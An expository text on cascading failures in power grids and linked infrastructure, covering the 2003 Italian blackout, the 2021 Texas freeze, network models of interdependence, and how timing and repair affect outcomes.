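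At 03:00 on 28 September 2003, Italy was importing a quarter of its electricity, according to the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) by UCTE, the association of grid operators in continental Europe. At 03:01 a 380 kV line in Switzerland, loaded to about 86% of its maximum, touched a tree and disconnected. The alternating voltages at its two ends were too far out of step, so a safety device prevented operators from reconnecting it.

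A second Swiss line took over part of the power, which raised its load to about 110% of its nominal capacity. It could carry that load for about 15 minutes, but the operators didn't know about the limit. At 03:11 the Swiss control centre phoned its counterpart in Rome and asked Italy to reduce its imports by 300 MW. Italy had done so by 03:21, but the reduction was too small. The investigators thought the right response was to switch off the Italian pumps that were using about 3,500 MW to refill hydroelectric reservoirs. At 03:25 the second line also hit a tree, and about 12 seconds later Italy had lost its main connections to the rest of Europe.

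Italy's grid was now isolated and short of about 6,600 MW. Automatic equipment disconnected pumps and customers using about 10,900 MW, which would have been more than enough if the generators had kept running. But generators producing about 7,500 MW also disconnected, for reasons such as overheated exhaust gas and low voltage. The frequency fell to 47.5 hertz, at which point the remaining generators shut down, and the country had blacked out two and a half minutes after the separation. *The Italian 2003 blackout* (Berizzi, 2004) likewise describes a sudden loss of all imports followed by too little load shedding.

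In this account, the collapse did not require a communication failure. The telephone call went through, but it came late and the request was too small. The investigators gave four main reasons: the failed reconnection, the slow and inadequate response, the instability of the grid as Italy separated, and the trees. SFOE, the Swiss energy office, objected that the reasons in UCTE's interim report were only the trigger, not the cause. But SFOE itself complained about Italy's slow response and the lack of binding rules for electricity trading.

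Communications did fail later. From 06:31, three hours after the collapse, the control centre in Rome received no data from the Florence area or from north of Rome, because a telecommunications network was down. It later lost data from Naples and Palermo too, and did not have all its data back until 13:17. Backup batteries running out would fit the delay, but that is a guess. The investigators thought the first loss had little effect on how long it took to restore power, while the later ones made the work harder to coordinate. In the south, crews had to drive to substations that engineers normally switched by remote control.

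In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) note that communication failures made the Italian blackout last longer, whereas in the model they make a blackout spread further. The later hours of the Italian blackout therefore look more like an escalating failure, in which one disruption slows the repair of another.

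On 20 May 1993, most of Italy separated from the European grid in a similar way, with a shortfall of 4,100 MW. Automatic load shedding worked, the frequency settled at about 48.8 hertz, and the separated grid kept running. The model can't reproduce this outcome, because under its rules everything cut off from the largest cluster stops.

### A connected grid can still be dark

In the model, a node works if it has a path to enough other nodes, but customers in a real grid also need that path to carry the power they use. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) tested how much this matters. Using data on 40 areas of the eastern North American grid and a standard test network, they simulated removing up to ten nodes from each. In some runs they chose the nodes at random. In others they started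 with the nodes that had the most links, carried the most power, carried the least power, or lay on the largest number of shortest paths between other nodes.

They then measured the damage in three ways. Two used only the network's connections: the average distance between nodes, and the connectivity loss, which is the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach. The third was the load lost in a power-flow simulation of cascading overloads.

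On average, targeted removals did more harm than random ones by each measure. The measures were much less consistent in individual cases. Across all the simulations, the correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was 0.477, so one measure accounts for only about 23% of the variation in the other. For random removals, it was 0.210. Many disturbances that cut nodes off from fewer than a tenth of the generators still caused very large blackouts, because the remaining lines could not carry the extra power.

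Which substations seemed to need the most protection also depended on the measure. Removing the nodes with the most links caused the greatest connectivity loss, but in the power-flow simulation, removing the nodes carrying the most power did the most damage. Losing ten of these blacked out 72% of the load on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten carrying the least power.

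The study shows that the two approaches disagree, but it did not check the power-flow simulation, which is also a model, against real blackouts. The case for trusting the power-flow results is that they include the physical laws that determine where electricity goes. Hines and colleagues also did not test two coupled networks. Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014) studied a grid coupled to the communication network that controls it in *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, and concluded that power-flow equations are essential there as well. They also proposed a way for operators to limit the damage, which first identifies the failures that physical disconnection makes unavoidable, then redistributes the remaining power so that no line overloads and every connected communication node has enough. In many of their scenarios, this came close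 to saving as much as possible.

### When links between networks help

A link between two networks can also be useful, for example by carrying spare power or a warning. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) uses a sandpile model to study two linked power grids. Grains of sand, which represent load, fall on nodes at random. When a node holds more grains than it has links, it topples and passes one grain to each neighbour, which may topple in turn. A few grains disappear on the way, so the sand doesn't build up forever.

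They began with two almost separate networks and gradually added links between them. As the share of nodes with a link to the other network rose from 0.05% to 7.5%, the chance that a cascade would topple more than half of one network fell by 70%, because the second network absorbed some of the load. With still more links, the chance rose again. The neighbour could pass on its own cascades more easily, and the extra links let the networks hold more sand in total, which fed larger cascades.

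The best number of links for one network is therefore between zero and the maximum. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2010), in *Sandpile cascades on interacting tree-like networks*, found that a few links make each network more stable but also make cascades that are large in both networks more frequent. When the two networks differ, for instance because cascades start more often in one of them, no number of links is best for both.

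Sand moves only to neighbouring nodes, whereas a failed power line can overload another hundreds of miles away, so a grid company can't use the 7.5% figure to decide how many lines to build. The links in this model, unlike those in the model of Buldyrev and his co-authors, share load between two grids of the same kind, and each grid can work without the other.

Korkali and colleagues returned to the original pair, a power grid and the communication network that controls it. They used a model of the Polish grid, with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines, and simulated overloads with power-flow equations. Because control cables tend to follow power lines, they copied the grid to make the communication network, then rewired 10% of the copy's links at random. They coupled a share q of the nodes, varying q from none to all, and removed 5% of the grid's nodes, about 119, at random.

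In their simulations the communication network has a job to do. Once per simulated minute, a control centre collects measurements from every node it can reach and calculates the smallest cuts in load and generation that would relieve the overloaded lines. The researchers tried three versions of the coupling:

- **Ideal:** communication nodes keep working when the grid fails, as they would with perfectly reliable batteries.
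- **Intermediate:** a communication node may fail when its area loses power. If the area has lost half its load, for example, the chance is 50%.
- **Vulnerable:** a communication failure also immediately disconnects the generators and customers at the same node.

They ran 1,000 random trials for each estimate and counted how often the grid could still supply at least half of its original load. This happened more often as q increased in the ideal and intermediate versions, where full coupling was best, but less often in the vulnerable version. When they ran Buldyrev and colleagues' model on the same networks, coupling again did harm, and the grid did best without any. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014), the preprint of this study, adds that the harm in the vulnerable version is slight when measured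 by the average load lost.

The outcome depends largely on whether a substation shuts down when it loses contact with its control centre. In most grids it keeps running without supervision, much as the Ohio grid did in August 2003 after its operators lost their alarms. Control networks also usually have backup batteries. The researchers therefore regard the vulnerable version as extreme and the intermediate one as plausible.

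But their comparison favours coupling in two ways. With q at zero, the simulated grid has no central control, so they measure the benefit of having a control centre rather than none. A company deciding whether to make an existing control system more dependent on the grid would face a different choice. The simulated control centre also always calculates the right cuts, and the nodes it can reach always carry them out. In Ohio the software stalled, and in Switzerland the operators asked for too little. The study shows that coupling can reduce risk when control works and failures rarely cross between the networks, but it doesn't measure how often real systems meet those conditions.

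The Polish data also show how much the original threshold of 2.4554 links per node depends on random wiring. The grid has an average of 2.42. If two randomly wired networks with that average depended on each other at every node, they would have no working cluster even before any damage. Real control cables largely follow the power lines, which makes the two networks much harder to split.

The random pairing of nodes also matters. In the simulations by Korkali and his co-authors, networks with large hubs were consistently the most robust, even when coupled. Their communication network was nearly a copy of the grid, so a hub's partner was usually another hub. In coupled networks, hubs therefore seem to become a weakness only when they depend on poorly connected partners.

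A simpler model based only on connections still ranked five network layouts by robustness in almost the same order as the power-flow model did, with hub-based networks the most robust and square grids the least.

### How the modellers reply

Valdez and colleagues, who include Buldyrev and Havlin, accept that their models are simplified. They say the models are meant to show which behaviours are possible and why, and that predicting what a particular grid will do is a job for engineering. They argue that a realistic model has so many parameters that it is very hard to tell which of them produces a given result. They also acknowledge the difference that Hines and colleagues found between overload models and connection models, and add that the order of failures can change the outcome only in overload models.

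This is a reasonable defence of the threshold. The mathematics is sound, and a system in which every substation shut down when its data link failed would be at risk of sudden collapse if the two networks followed different routes. The defence is weaker for the Italian example, which the same review still cites as evidence that failing communication networks speed up the failure of a power grid, although UCTE's timeline of the 2003 blackout puts the loss of data in Rome three hours after the grid collapsed.

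## How failures cross between electricity, gas, water and communications

A failure often takes time to cross from one system to another because the second system has something in reserve. After Italy's grid collapsed in 2003, for example, the control centre in Rome kept receiving data from the north for about three hours. An electric pump stops when the power fails, but a waterworks can store water in a tower, which keeps the taps running until the tower is empty. Mobile-phone masts often have batteries that last a few hours. Hospitals and telephone exchanges have diesel generators, which can run as long as somebody delivers fuel.

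Suppose a town loses power at noon. Its phone mast has batteries for four hours, its water tower holds enough for six, and its hospital has fuel for two days. If power returns at three o'clock, the phones and taps keep working throughout. If the outage continues, the phones fail at four and the taps run dry at six. After two days the hospital needs more fuel, but the depot may have no electricity to pump diesel and no phone service to take orders.

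Write T for the length of the power cut and B for the reserve. The dependent service is down for

T − B if T is longer than B, and not at all otherwise.

Shortening a power cut can therefore help other services more than it helps electricity customers. In the town, shortening a ten-hour outage to five hours reduces the time without phones from six hours to one. The formula applies only if the reserve was full at the start, and batteries may still be recharging after an earlier cut.

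Fuel deliveries also limit how long generators can run when many sites need fuel at once. If each generator burns a tankful a day and the local lorry can fill 20 tanks a day, the lorry can keep 20 generators running indefinitely. If 50 start at once, 30 run out of fuel after the first day.

The North American blackout of August 2003 first disrupted services that had no backup. Cleveland's water pumps stopped and water pressure fell, and New York's subway trains halted, many between stations. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reports that parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. It puts the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion, and Canada lost 18.9 million working hours. These totals don't separate the direct harm of the power cuts from the harm caused by failures in other services. *Empirical Framework for Characterizing Infrastructure Failure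 Interdependencies*, a 2007 article, uses press and official accounts to compare such knock-on failures in 2003 with those after an ice storm in Quebec and three Florida hurricanes.

In 2003, failures spread mostly outwards from the grid. A failure can also travel back if the grid depends heavily on one of the systems it supplies.

### The Texas freeze of February 2021

Many power stations in Texas burn natural gas, and the wells and processing plants that supply the gas need electricity. In February 2021 a cold spell disrupted both industries. More than 4.5 million Texans lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 people died, most of them because of the power cuts. The main account is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation.

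Power stations measure the pressure in their boilers with thin pipes of standing water, called sensing lines. If the water freezes, the instruments give false readings and the controls may shut the unit down. One Texan coal unit tripped at 577 MW because a frozen line wrongly indicated too much water in a steam drum. In a neighbouring grid, six inches of uninsulated tubing disabled a pump and eventually an 899 MW unit. Ice also coated the blades of wind turbines and blocked air intakes. From 8 to 20 February, 1,045 generating units across Texas and the south-central states had 4,124 failures, counting partial losses of output and failed starts. Of the failures caused by freezing, 81% happened at temperatures within the unit's stated design limit.

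Gas comes out of the ground with water in it, which can freeze and block the wellhead. Some companies shut their wells before that could happen. Other wells shut down automatically when their water tanks filled up, because ice on the roads kept away the lorries that empty them. At the worst point, gas production in Texas was 70% below its January average.

Gas networks also have a reserve. Before the storm, pipeline companies packed extra gas into their pipes and drew on underground storage, so a frozen well did not necessarily affect a power station at once. When gas did run short, contracts influenced who lost it. Many power stations had bought gas or pipeline space on terms that let the supplier put other customers first. Only 29% of the gas-fired units with unplanned outages from fuel shortages had firm contracts for both gas and pipeline space.

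### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid in most of the state. At 20:00 on 14 February its customers were using 69,871 MW, a winter record. At about 22:00 generating units began to fail faster, and the grid lost roughly another 6,000 MW over three hours. Freezing caused more than half of these losses. Shortly after midnight the grid's frequency began to fall below its normal 60 hertz. ERCOT first paid large customers to switch off, then ordered load shedding.

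| Time on 15 February | Frequency (hertz) | Load shedding ordered so far (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 01:20 | 59.944 | 1,000 |
| 01:45 | 59.820 | 2,000 |
| 01:50 | 59.496 | 5,000 |
| 01:55 | 59.306 | 8,500 |
| 02:02 | just above 60 | 10,500 |

Generators producing about 17,000 MW had relays that would disconnect them if the frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for nine minutes. That was 28% of all the power still being generated, and losing it could have blacked out the whole ERCOT grid. The frequency dropped below the limit at 01:51 and stayed there for four minutes and 23 seconds. It bottomed out at 59.304 hertz, just above the 59.3 at which automatic load shedding would have disconnected the first 5% of customers. (A few relays acted slightly early and cut off 276 MW.)

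The operators had prevented a collapse, but generators kept failing. From the morning of 15 February, an average of 34,000 MW of generating capacity was unavailable for more than two days, and by 19:00 that day load shedding had reached 20,000 MW. Utilities normally rotate such cuts so that nobody is without power for long. These cuts were too large to rotate properly, because utilities had to spare hospitals and other critical customers and keep at least a quarter of the load in reserve for automatic shedding. In places they used up some of that reserve, which left the grid with less protection if the frequency fell again.

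Texas had few links to other grids, and ERCOT could import only a little over 1,000 MW. Among neighbouring grid operators, SPP had an average of 20,000 MW of generation unavailable at its worst, and the southern part of MISO had 14,500 MW. Together they lost about as much generation as ERCOT and served a similar total demand, but they could import nearly 13,000 MW from the east, where the weather was milder. At their worst points they shed a combined 3,418 MW of load, about a sixth of ERCOT's total.

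### How much of the damage went round the loop

The load shedding disconnected gas wells and processing plants as well as homes. Most of the gas facilities the investigators surveyed were not on the utilities' lists of critical customers. ERCOT had not foreseen the problem because it orders the cuts but lets local utilities choose which circuits to disconnect. The application form for the lists stated that it did not apply to "field services", which may have discouraged some gas producers from applying.

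The failures therefore formed a loop in which power stations failed, ERCOT shed load, gas facilities lost power, less gas reached the pipelines, and more power stations ran short of fuel. But the cold was affecting every part of the loop at the same time, and could stop a well or a power station on its own.

FERC and NERC attribute 58% of the fall in gas production to freezing and other direct effects of the weather. They attribute 23.5% to loss of power, though elsewhere they give 21.5% for what seems to be the same quantity. Some of those power losses were caused by load shedding and others by the storm bringing down power lines. The investigators could not work out how much of the lost gas was due to each, because gas companies had reported their losses by the "gas day", which runs from 9:00 to 9:00 the next day. The figures for 14 February therefore include nearly eight hours of load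 shedding on the 15th.

Loss of power accounted for 18.1% of the lost production on that first gas day and 21.6% on 17 February, when production was lowest. If load shedding had been the main cause of the gas shortage, we would expect a larger increase. Of the gas-fired units that had fuel-supply problems, 60% had one before any load shedding began. The other 40% had their first problem later, which is consistent with load shedding worsening the gas shortage, but the coldest days also came later.

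A rough calculation gives an idea of the loop's size. Gas-supply problems caused 27.3% of the 4,124 generator failures. If gas lost to power cuts did its proportionate share of the harm, then

0.235 × 0.273 ≈ 0.064,

or about 6% of the failures came round the loop from electricity to gas and back. Even if power cuts had caused every gas shortage, the share could not exceed 27%. Freezing alone caused 44%, and another 21% were mechanical and electrical faults, which became more common as the temperature fell. The 6% is probably too high as a measure of load shedding, because it includes wells that lost power when ice damaged a line. It could be too low if the last few per cent of missing gas did more harm than the first, for instance by dropping the pressure in a pipeline below what a power station needs. All these figures count failures over two weeks and several states, so they may hide a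 stronger loop in one part of Texas.

The loop almost certainly had little to do with the near-collapse. ERCOT first shed load at 01:20 and the frequency reached its lowest point 34 minutes later, which left very little time for the lost gas production to empty the pipelines and stop more generators. The loop would have deepened or prolonged the shortage over the following days. In Gillette and colleagues' terms, the crisis began as a common-cause failure and the loop then added some cascading and escalation.

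Gas and electricity in Texas depended on each other less strongly than the networks in the model of Buldyrev et al., where every node fails as soon as its partner does. Many Texan power stations didn't burn gas, many wells kept their electricity, and the pipelines held a reserve of gas.

### From gas to water

Several of these chains of failure ended in the water supply. Pipes burst in the cold, and power cuts lowered the pressure in the mains. Authorities told more than 14 million people, in cities including Austin, Houston and San Antonio, to boil their water. In Denton, north of Dallas, the failure spread from gas to electricity to water when the city lost its gas supply and then had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations.

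The burst pipes and the idle pumps both reduced water pressure at the tap. Pumps could restart when the power returned, but pressure could not fully recover in broken mains until they were repaired, so restoring electricity did not restore water everywhere at once. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, whom FERC and NERC cite, estimated the total loss to the Texas economy at $80 billion to $130 billion.

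### The winters that followed

In June 2021, Texas passed a law that addressed both the common cause of the failures, cold weather, and the loop between gas and electricity. It required power stations and important gas facilities to prepare for cold weather and undergo inspections. It also ordered regulators to map the electricity supply chain and decide which gas facilities should keep their power during load shedding. A gas facility could get this protection only if it was ready to operate in the cold, because a frozen well can't supply gas even if it has power.

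Winter Storm Fern tested the arrangements when it reached Texas in January 2026. ERCOT, the grid operator, says in its *Post-Event Report Winter Storm Fern* (2026) that it got through without an energy emergency or a system-wide outage, and credits mandatory winter preparation and inspections, among other things.

FERC and NERC's joint *System Performance Review of the Winter 2026 Arctic Cold Period*, published in September 2026, covers the whole country. FERC said when announcing it that neither the gas nor the electricity system had suffered significant disruption. Gas production had fallen only moderately, and generator outages were about as large as in January 2025. The January 2025 outages peaked at 71,022 MW, and operators did not have to shed load manually, according to FERC and NERC's *January 2025 Arctic Events*. Howland's (2026) news article, *Unplanned power plant outages fell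 sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*, seems to contradict this similarity, but the sharp fall is presumably relative to earlier storms.

In 2021, unplanned outages in Texas and its neighbours peaked at 65,622 MW and ended in the largest deliberate power cut in American history. The 2025 figure covers different regions, so the two aren't directly comparable, but it shows that a great deal of capacity can fail without a blackout if enough power remains and can reach the places that need it. According to Howland's article, transfers between regions and better preparation were main reasons blackouts were avoided in early 2026.

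The agencies credit the improvement partly to their own earlier recommendations, so they are not neutral judges. They also cite emergency orders from the Secretary of Energy that made more generation available, and nobody knows how the old equipment would have performed in the same weather. NERC's president, Jim Robb, said the storms had "brought the system close to the edge". In the review, the agencies still call for more gas infrastructure and better communication between the gas and electricity industries, so they evidently don't think the link between the two is safe yet.

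### How often failures cross

Texas was an exceptional event, so we learn little from it about how often an ordinary power cut stops the water or the phones. Researchers in the Netherlands tried to find out from the news. Every day they added reports of serious infrastructure failures around the world to a database, recording which failures had led to others. In *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies*, Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2010) looked for patterns in the European cases among the more than 4,500 records collected by June 2009.

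Van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2011), in *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures*, found that cascades between infrastructures were not rare but followed a small number of routes. These routes were one-way, with hardly any loops, and centred on energy and telecommunications. Most cascades stopped quickly.

Almost every system needs electricity and communications, so a failure of either can spread to many others. However, most power cuts are probably too short to exhaust the reserves of several systems in turn.

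News reports are an uneven record, though. Journalists are unlikely to write about a power cut in which every mast switched to its batteries and every pump restarted, so the database probably makes power cuts look more likely to spread to other networks than they are. But journalists covering a city without power may also leave out a small waterworks that stopped, which makes spread look less likely. We don't know which error is larger.

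Loops are especially easy to miss. A reporter in Texas could see that the power was out and gas was short, but not that the outages had caused part of the gas shortage. FERC and NERC had data from the companies and still could not measure how much the load shedding had reduced the gas supply. The rarity of loops in news reports is therefore only moderate evidence that they are rare.

Van Eeten and colleagues concluded that their results weakened the case for more intrusive government oversight of infrastructure. A count of incidents may not support that conclusion, because it gives the Texas freeze the same weight as a failed telephone exchange, and a few very large events can do more damage than all the rest. Texas had already tried a lighter approach. After a similar freeze in 2011, investigators published detailed advice on protecting power stations from the cold. When the 2021 inquiry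 asked owners and operators in ERCOT and southern MISO about this advice and a later voluntary guideline, over 40% said they had not adopted specific recommendations.

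## When timing changes the outcome

In some cascade models, the outcome is the same whether a given set of failures happens all at once or over a year. These models help show which features of a real system make timing matter.

### Models in which timing makes no difference

In the simplest connectivity model, a customer has power as long as an unbroken path leads to a power station, and nobody repairs anything. If ten nodes are removed from such a network, the same customers lose power whether the nodes are removed together or one at a time in any order, because a customer keeps power if at least one path avoids all ten. The same is true of two networks that depend on each other, because any component with enough support to survive all ten losses at once also has enough after the first five.

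The timing of failures can change the outcome in models that keep only the largest cluster, such as the one by Buldyrev and colleagues. Suppose eight villages, each with its own exchange, lie along one telephone cable. If exchange 4 fails, villages 5 to 8 form the largest group, and villages 1 to 3 lose service permanently. If exchange 6 fails later, only villages 7 and 8 still have service. If exchanges 4 and 6 had failed together, villages 1 to 3 would have been the largest group, and three villages would have kept service instead of two. In a very large random network, one cluster is usually far bigger than the rest, so this effect hardly matters.

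Stippinger and Kertész (2013), in *Enhancing resilience of interdependent networks by healing*, simulated two interdependent square grids that lost nodes one by one. Without repair, the grids collapsed after attacks on about 31% of the nodes, which agrees well with earlier work that removed the nodes all at once. A small difference remains because some nodes in a mass removal would have failed anyway, whereas every attack in a sequence hits a node that still works.

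A slow cascade is better for customers than a fast one, even if both lead to the same end state, because most customers keep their service until the later failures.

A branching process with a constant propagation rate λ also ignores timing. Each initiating failure leads to an average total of 1 ÷ (1 − λ) failures, so n of them lead to

n ÷ (1 − λ).

If each failure causes 0.39 others on average, the upper estimate from the North American utility records, 100 initial failures lead to about 164 failures in total, whether they start one large cascade or a hundred small ones. This calculation assumes that a failure causes as many others when 50 lines are already out as when none are.

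Even then the cost may depend on timing. If the cost of an event rose with the square of its size, and the number of further failures followed a Poisson distribution, the large cascade would cost about 60 times as much as the hundred small ones. The square is an arbitrary choice, but the large cascade would cost more whenever cost grows faster than the number of failures.

### Readjusting between failures

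Four identical power lines, each rated at 310 MW, carry 900 MW into a city. They share the power equally, so each carries 225 MW. If one line fails, the other three carry 300 MW each, which is within their rating, so the lines satisfy the N-1 rule.

If two of the four lines fail together, the other two carry 450 MW each. Both trip, and the city loses all 900 MW. Suppose instead that one line fails at noon and operators cut the total flow to 600 MW over the next half hour, which puts 200 MW on each of the three remaining lines. When a second line fails at one o'clock, the last two carry 300 MW each and stay in service.

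| Lines lost | Power still flowing if they fail together | Power still flowing if operators readjust after each loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 MW | 900 MW |
| 2 | 0 | 600 MW |
| 3 | 0 | 300 MW |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The right-hand column assumes that operators cut the flow by 300 MW after each loss and that nobody repairs a line. Timing determines the outcome when two or three lines fail, but makes no difference to the flow when one or all four fail. Under the village hall formula, the largest flow that can survive the next loss falls from 930 MW to 620 MW after one line fails, and to 310 MW after a second.

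If the city has idle power stations, operators can start them and import less without disconnecting any customers. Otherwise they must shed 300 MW of load, and those customers will certainly lose power to prevent a blackout that might never have happened. If the deliberate outage and the blackout would last equally long, and only the megawatts count, shedding is worthwhile when the chance of another failure before the repair is above one in three. It is worthwhile at a much lower chance if a local collapse could spread, as the one in Ohio did in 2003.

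Operators also need enough time to make the cut, and in Ohio the second large line failed before the permitted half hour was over.

### Planning rules for a second loss

Long-term grid planners draw the same distinction. NERC's *Standard TPL-001-4* lists the losses that North American planners must study. When one generator, line or transformer fails after another, the standard classes the pair as an extreme event if the second failure comes "prior to System adjustments", and as an ordinary planning event if operators have time to adjust the system in between.

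Planners must correct a grid that can't meet the required performance in a planning event. They must also study extreme events and consider ways to reduce the harm, but they needn't build a grid that withstands every one. The four lines into the city could therefore be acceptable, even though losing two at once would black out the city.

The simultaneous loss of two adjacent circuits on the same towers does count as a planning event. A single falling tower can take out both circuits, so planners can't treat the failures as independent. They may, however, rely on disconnecting some customers to get through the event.

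NERC's *TPL-001-5.1*, a later version, also requires planners to test the grid while equipment is already out of service for known reasons. A line out for maintenance reduces the margin, so the next single failure acts like the second of two. According to Texas RE (2024), which enforces NERC's standards in Texas, the requirements took effect on 1 July 2023, though planners had two more years to draw up remedies for single points of failure in protection systems.

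Neither version was enough for a cold spell like that of February 2021, when the cold weakened hundreds of power stations and raised demand at the same time. Kang's (2025) presentation for ERCOT, *NERC Reliability Standard TPL-008-1*, explains a separate standard for such events, covering extreme heat and cold, which FERC had called for in June 2023. Under TPL-008-1, planners start from a model of an extreme day in which they have already adjusted the load, generation, lines and transfers between regions for the temperature. This tests a common-cause failure better than adding one more item to a list of separate losses, but it depends on how well planners predict what the weather would disable.

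### How many components are down at once

A utility has 1,000 failures a year, and each takes four hours to repair. A year has 8,760 hours, so the average number of components down at any moment is

m = 1,000 × 4 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 0.46.

If the failures are independent, happen at a steady average rate and never have to wait for a repair crew, the number down follows a Poisson distribution. The chance that exactly k components are down is

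m^k × e^(−m) ÷ k!

where k! means 1 × 2 × … × k, and 0! is 1.

| Components down at once | Share of the time | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.3% | 5,549 |
| 1 | 28.9% | 2,534 |
| 2 | 6.6% | 578 |
| 3 | 1.0% | 88 |
| 4 or more | 0.13% | 11 |

Failures occur at random times, so some overlap. Two or more components are down at once for about 28 days a year in total, whereas failures spaced evenly, one every 8.8 hours, would never overlap. An operator who prepares only for single failures will therefore soon face more than one at once. Large overlaps are extremely rare, and ten or more components would be down together for an average of two milliseconds a year.

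If all 1,000 components fail at the same moment and stay down for four hours, the total outage is 4,000 component-hours, the same as when the failures are spread over the year. The average loss is also the same for customers who each depend on only one component. But a system that can spare three components but not 1,000 can keep running when the failures are spread out, and goes down when they all happen at once.

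The assumption about repair crews also matters much more when the failures coincide. Suppose the utility has ten crews. If the 1,000 failures are spread at random over a year, all ten crews are almost never busy at once. If the failures all happen at once, the crews repair ten components every four hours and finish after almost 17 days. The total outage grows to 202,000 component-hours, about 50 times as much, although each repair still takes four hours.

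Faster recovery makes overlapping failures less likely. After any one failure, the chance of another within four hours is 1 − e^(−m), or about 37%, where m is the average number of failures in four hours. If operators can readjust the system in half an hour, the chance of another failure before they finish is only 5.5%. These figures understate the risk for power lines, because storms cause many failures close together even without a cascade.

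### Networks that stay down

In the Poisson calculation, the system returns to its original state once crews have repaired the extra faults from a burst of failures. Some networks may not recover so easily.

*Spontaneous recovery in dynamical networks* (Majdandzic, Podobnik and colleagues, 2014) models networks that shut down abruptly and can later become active again without outside help. *Multiple Tipping Points and Optimal Repairing in Interacting Networks* (Majdandzic, Braunstein and colleagues, 2015) models two such networks that depend on each other. Nodes develop faults at random, and each fault takes a long time to repair. A node without a fault may also stop because too few of its neighbours are working. It can restart quickly, but is likely to stop again if the neighbours are still down.

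In the paper's example, each node has 16 neighbours and is at risk when eight or fewer of them work. The equations also describe a single network if we set the dependence between the two to zero. Let p be the share of nodes with a fault of their own, a the share not working for any reason, and F(a) the chance that at most eight of a node's 16 neighbours are working. With the example's spread parameter of 0.6,

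a = p + 0.6 × (1 − p) × F(a).

When 20% of the nodes have faults, this equation has two stable solutions. In one, just over 20% of the nodes are down, almost all because of their own faults. In the other, about 64% are down, and most of these have no fault and would work if their neighbours did. The failure rate and the repair time are the same in both, so which state the network is in depends on its history.

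Suppose a burst of new faults raises p from 20% to 30%. Above about 28% the healthier solution no longer exists, so the network shifts to the worse one. Crews then repair the extra faults and bring p back to 20%, but 64% of the nodes stay down. The network recovers only if p falls below about 17.5%. If the same extra faults had arrived over ten repair times instead of one, p would have risen to only about 21%, and the network would have stayed healthy.

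Shorter repairs help before and after such a burst. For a failure rate f and a repair time τ, the share of nodes with faults is 1 − e^(−fτ). (The paper gives this as e^(−fτ), using p for the rate, but that is the share without faults.) Halving the repair time reduces this share from 20% to 11%, which is low enough for the network to leave the worse state.

Networks that depend on each other get stuck in a failed state more easily than a single network does. When 16% of the nodes in each of two linked networks have faults, the 2015 model has four stable states: both networks healthy, both largely down, or either one down alone. A single network with 16% faults would always recover, according to the formula above.

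It isn't clear how many infrastructure networks behave like this. The 2015 paper compares its model with financial networks, and a power station doesn't stop just because eight of its 16 neighbours have stopped. The model is most likely to apply to systems whose components need one another to restart. For those systems, the number of faults and the average repair time would not be enough to predict how long an outage lasts.

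### Repair during a cascade

Crews may also begin repairs while a cascade is still spreading. *Recovery of Interdependent Networks* (Di Muro, La Rocca and colleagues, 2015) adds repair to the two-network model of Buldyrev and colleagues. At each stage of the cascade, crews can repair a failed node and its partner in the other network if each adjoins the working part of its own network. Each such pair has a probability γ of being back in service before the next stage.

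The rule limits repairs to the edge of the working cluster because a node repaired further out would be cut off and fail again. It is also easier to bring equipment to a site next to a working network.

For a given initial loss there is a critical value of γ. Above it the networks recover completely, and below it they collapse completely. Partial recovery is never the final state in this model. The outcome also depends on the size of the initial loss:

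- If the loss is small enough, the networks survive even without repairs. With randomly wired networks and five links per node, that means a loss of up to about 51%, by the threshold given earlier.
- For larger losses, the networks survive only if γ is high enough.
- Beyond a further limit, they collapse even if crews repair every eligible pair at every stage.

Repairs take time, so γ depends on how long a stage lasts. If repairs take four hours on average and are equally likely to finish at any moment, γ is 0.4% for a one-minute stage and 63% for a four-hour stage. Repair is therefore unlikely to stop a cascade of overloads, where the next line may fail within seconds. It is much more likely to stop a cascade where the next system has a battery or a water tower, because the reserve lengthens the stage.

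Stippinger and Kertész model a network that forms new links instead of repairing the broken part. After a node fails, each pair of its surviving neighbours becomes linked with probability w. When w is 5%, the sudden collapse comes after attacks on about 34% of the nodes instead of 31%. When w is above about 35%, the working cluster shrinks smoothly to nothing instead of collapsing suddenly.

A short calculation gives nearly the same limit. When a node in a square grid fails, each of its four neighbours loses one link. The four neighbours form six pairs, so they gain 6w new links between them on average. Each new link adds one link to each of two neighbours, so the gains offset the losses when 12w = 4, or w = 1/3.

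Healing in which the neighbours of a failed node form new links needs time between failures. If a whole district fails at once, many of those neighbours are gone too. Stippinger and Kertész did not simulate healing after a mass failure, so their results don't show how much of the benefit would be lost. They also describe their starting grid and the unlimited length of the new links as unrealistic.

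### Swings before the grid settles

When a line fails, the power on the other lines swings above and below its new level before settling. A relay that reacts to the swing may disconnect a line that would have been safe a few seconds later.

In *Cascading Failures as Continuous Phase-Space Transitions*, Yang and Motter (2017) simulated these swings in a model of Iceland's grid, which has 35 generators and 203 lines. They calculated the highest steady load that each line would carry after the loss of any other single line, then set its capacity 10% above that. The grid therefore satisfied the N-1 rule for steady loads. They then removed, one at a time, the 68 lines whose loss left the network connected. Ten of the removals caused further failures.

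In one of these cases, a line overloaded after 0.2 seconds and was disconnected, which overloaded other lines and split the grid into five parts. Had the first line stayed in service, its load would have settled within its capacity. The usual N-1 check would have missed the problem because it compares steady states.

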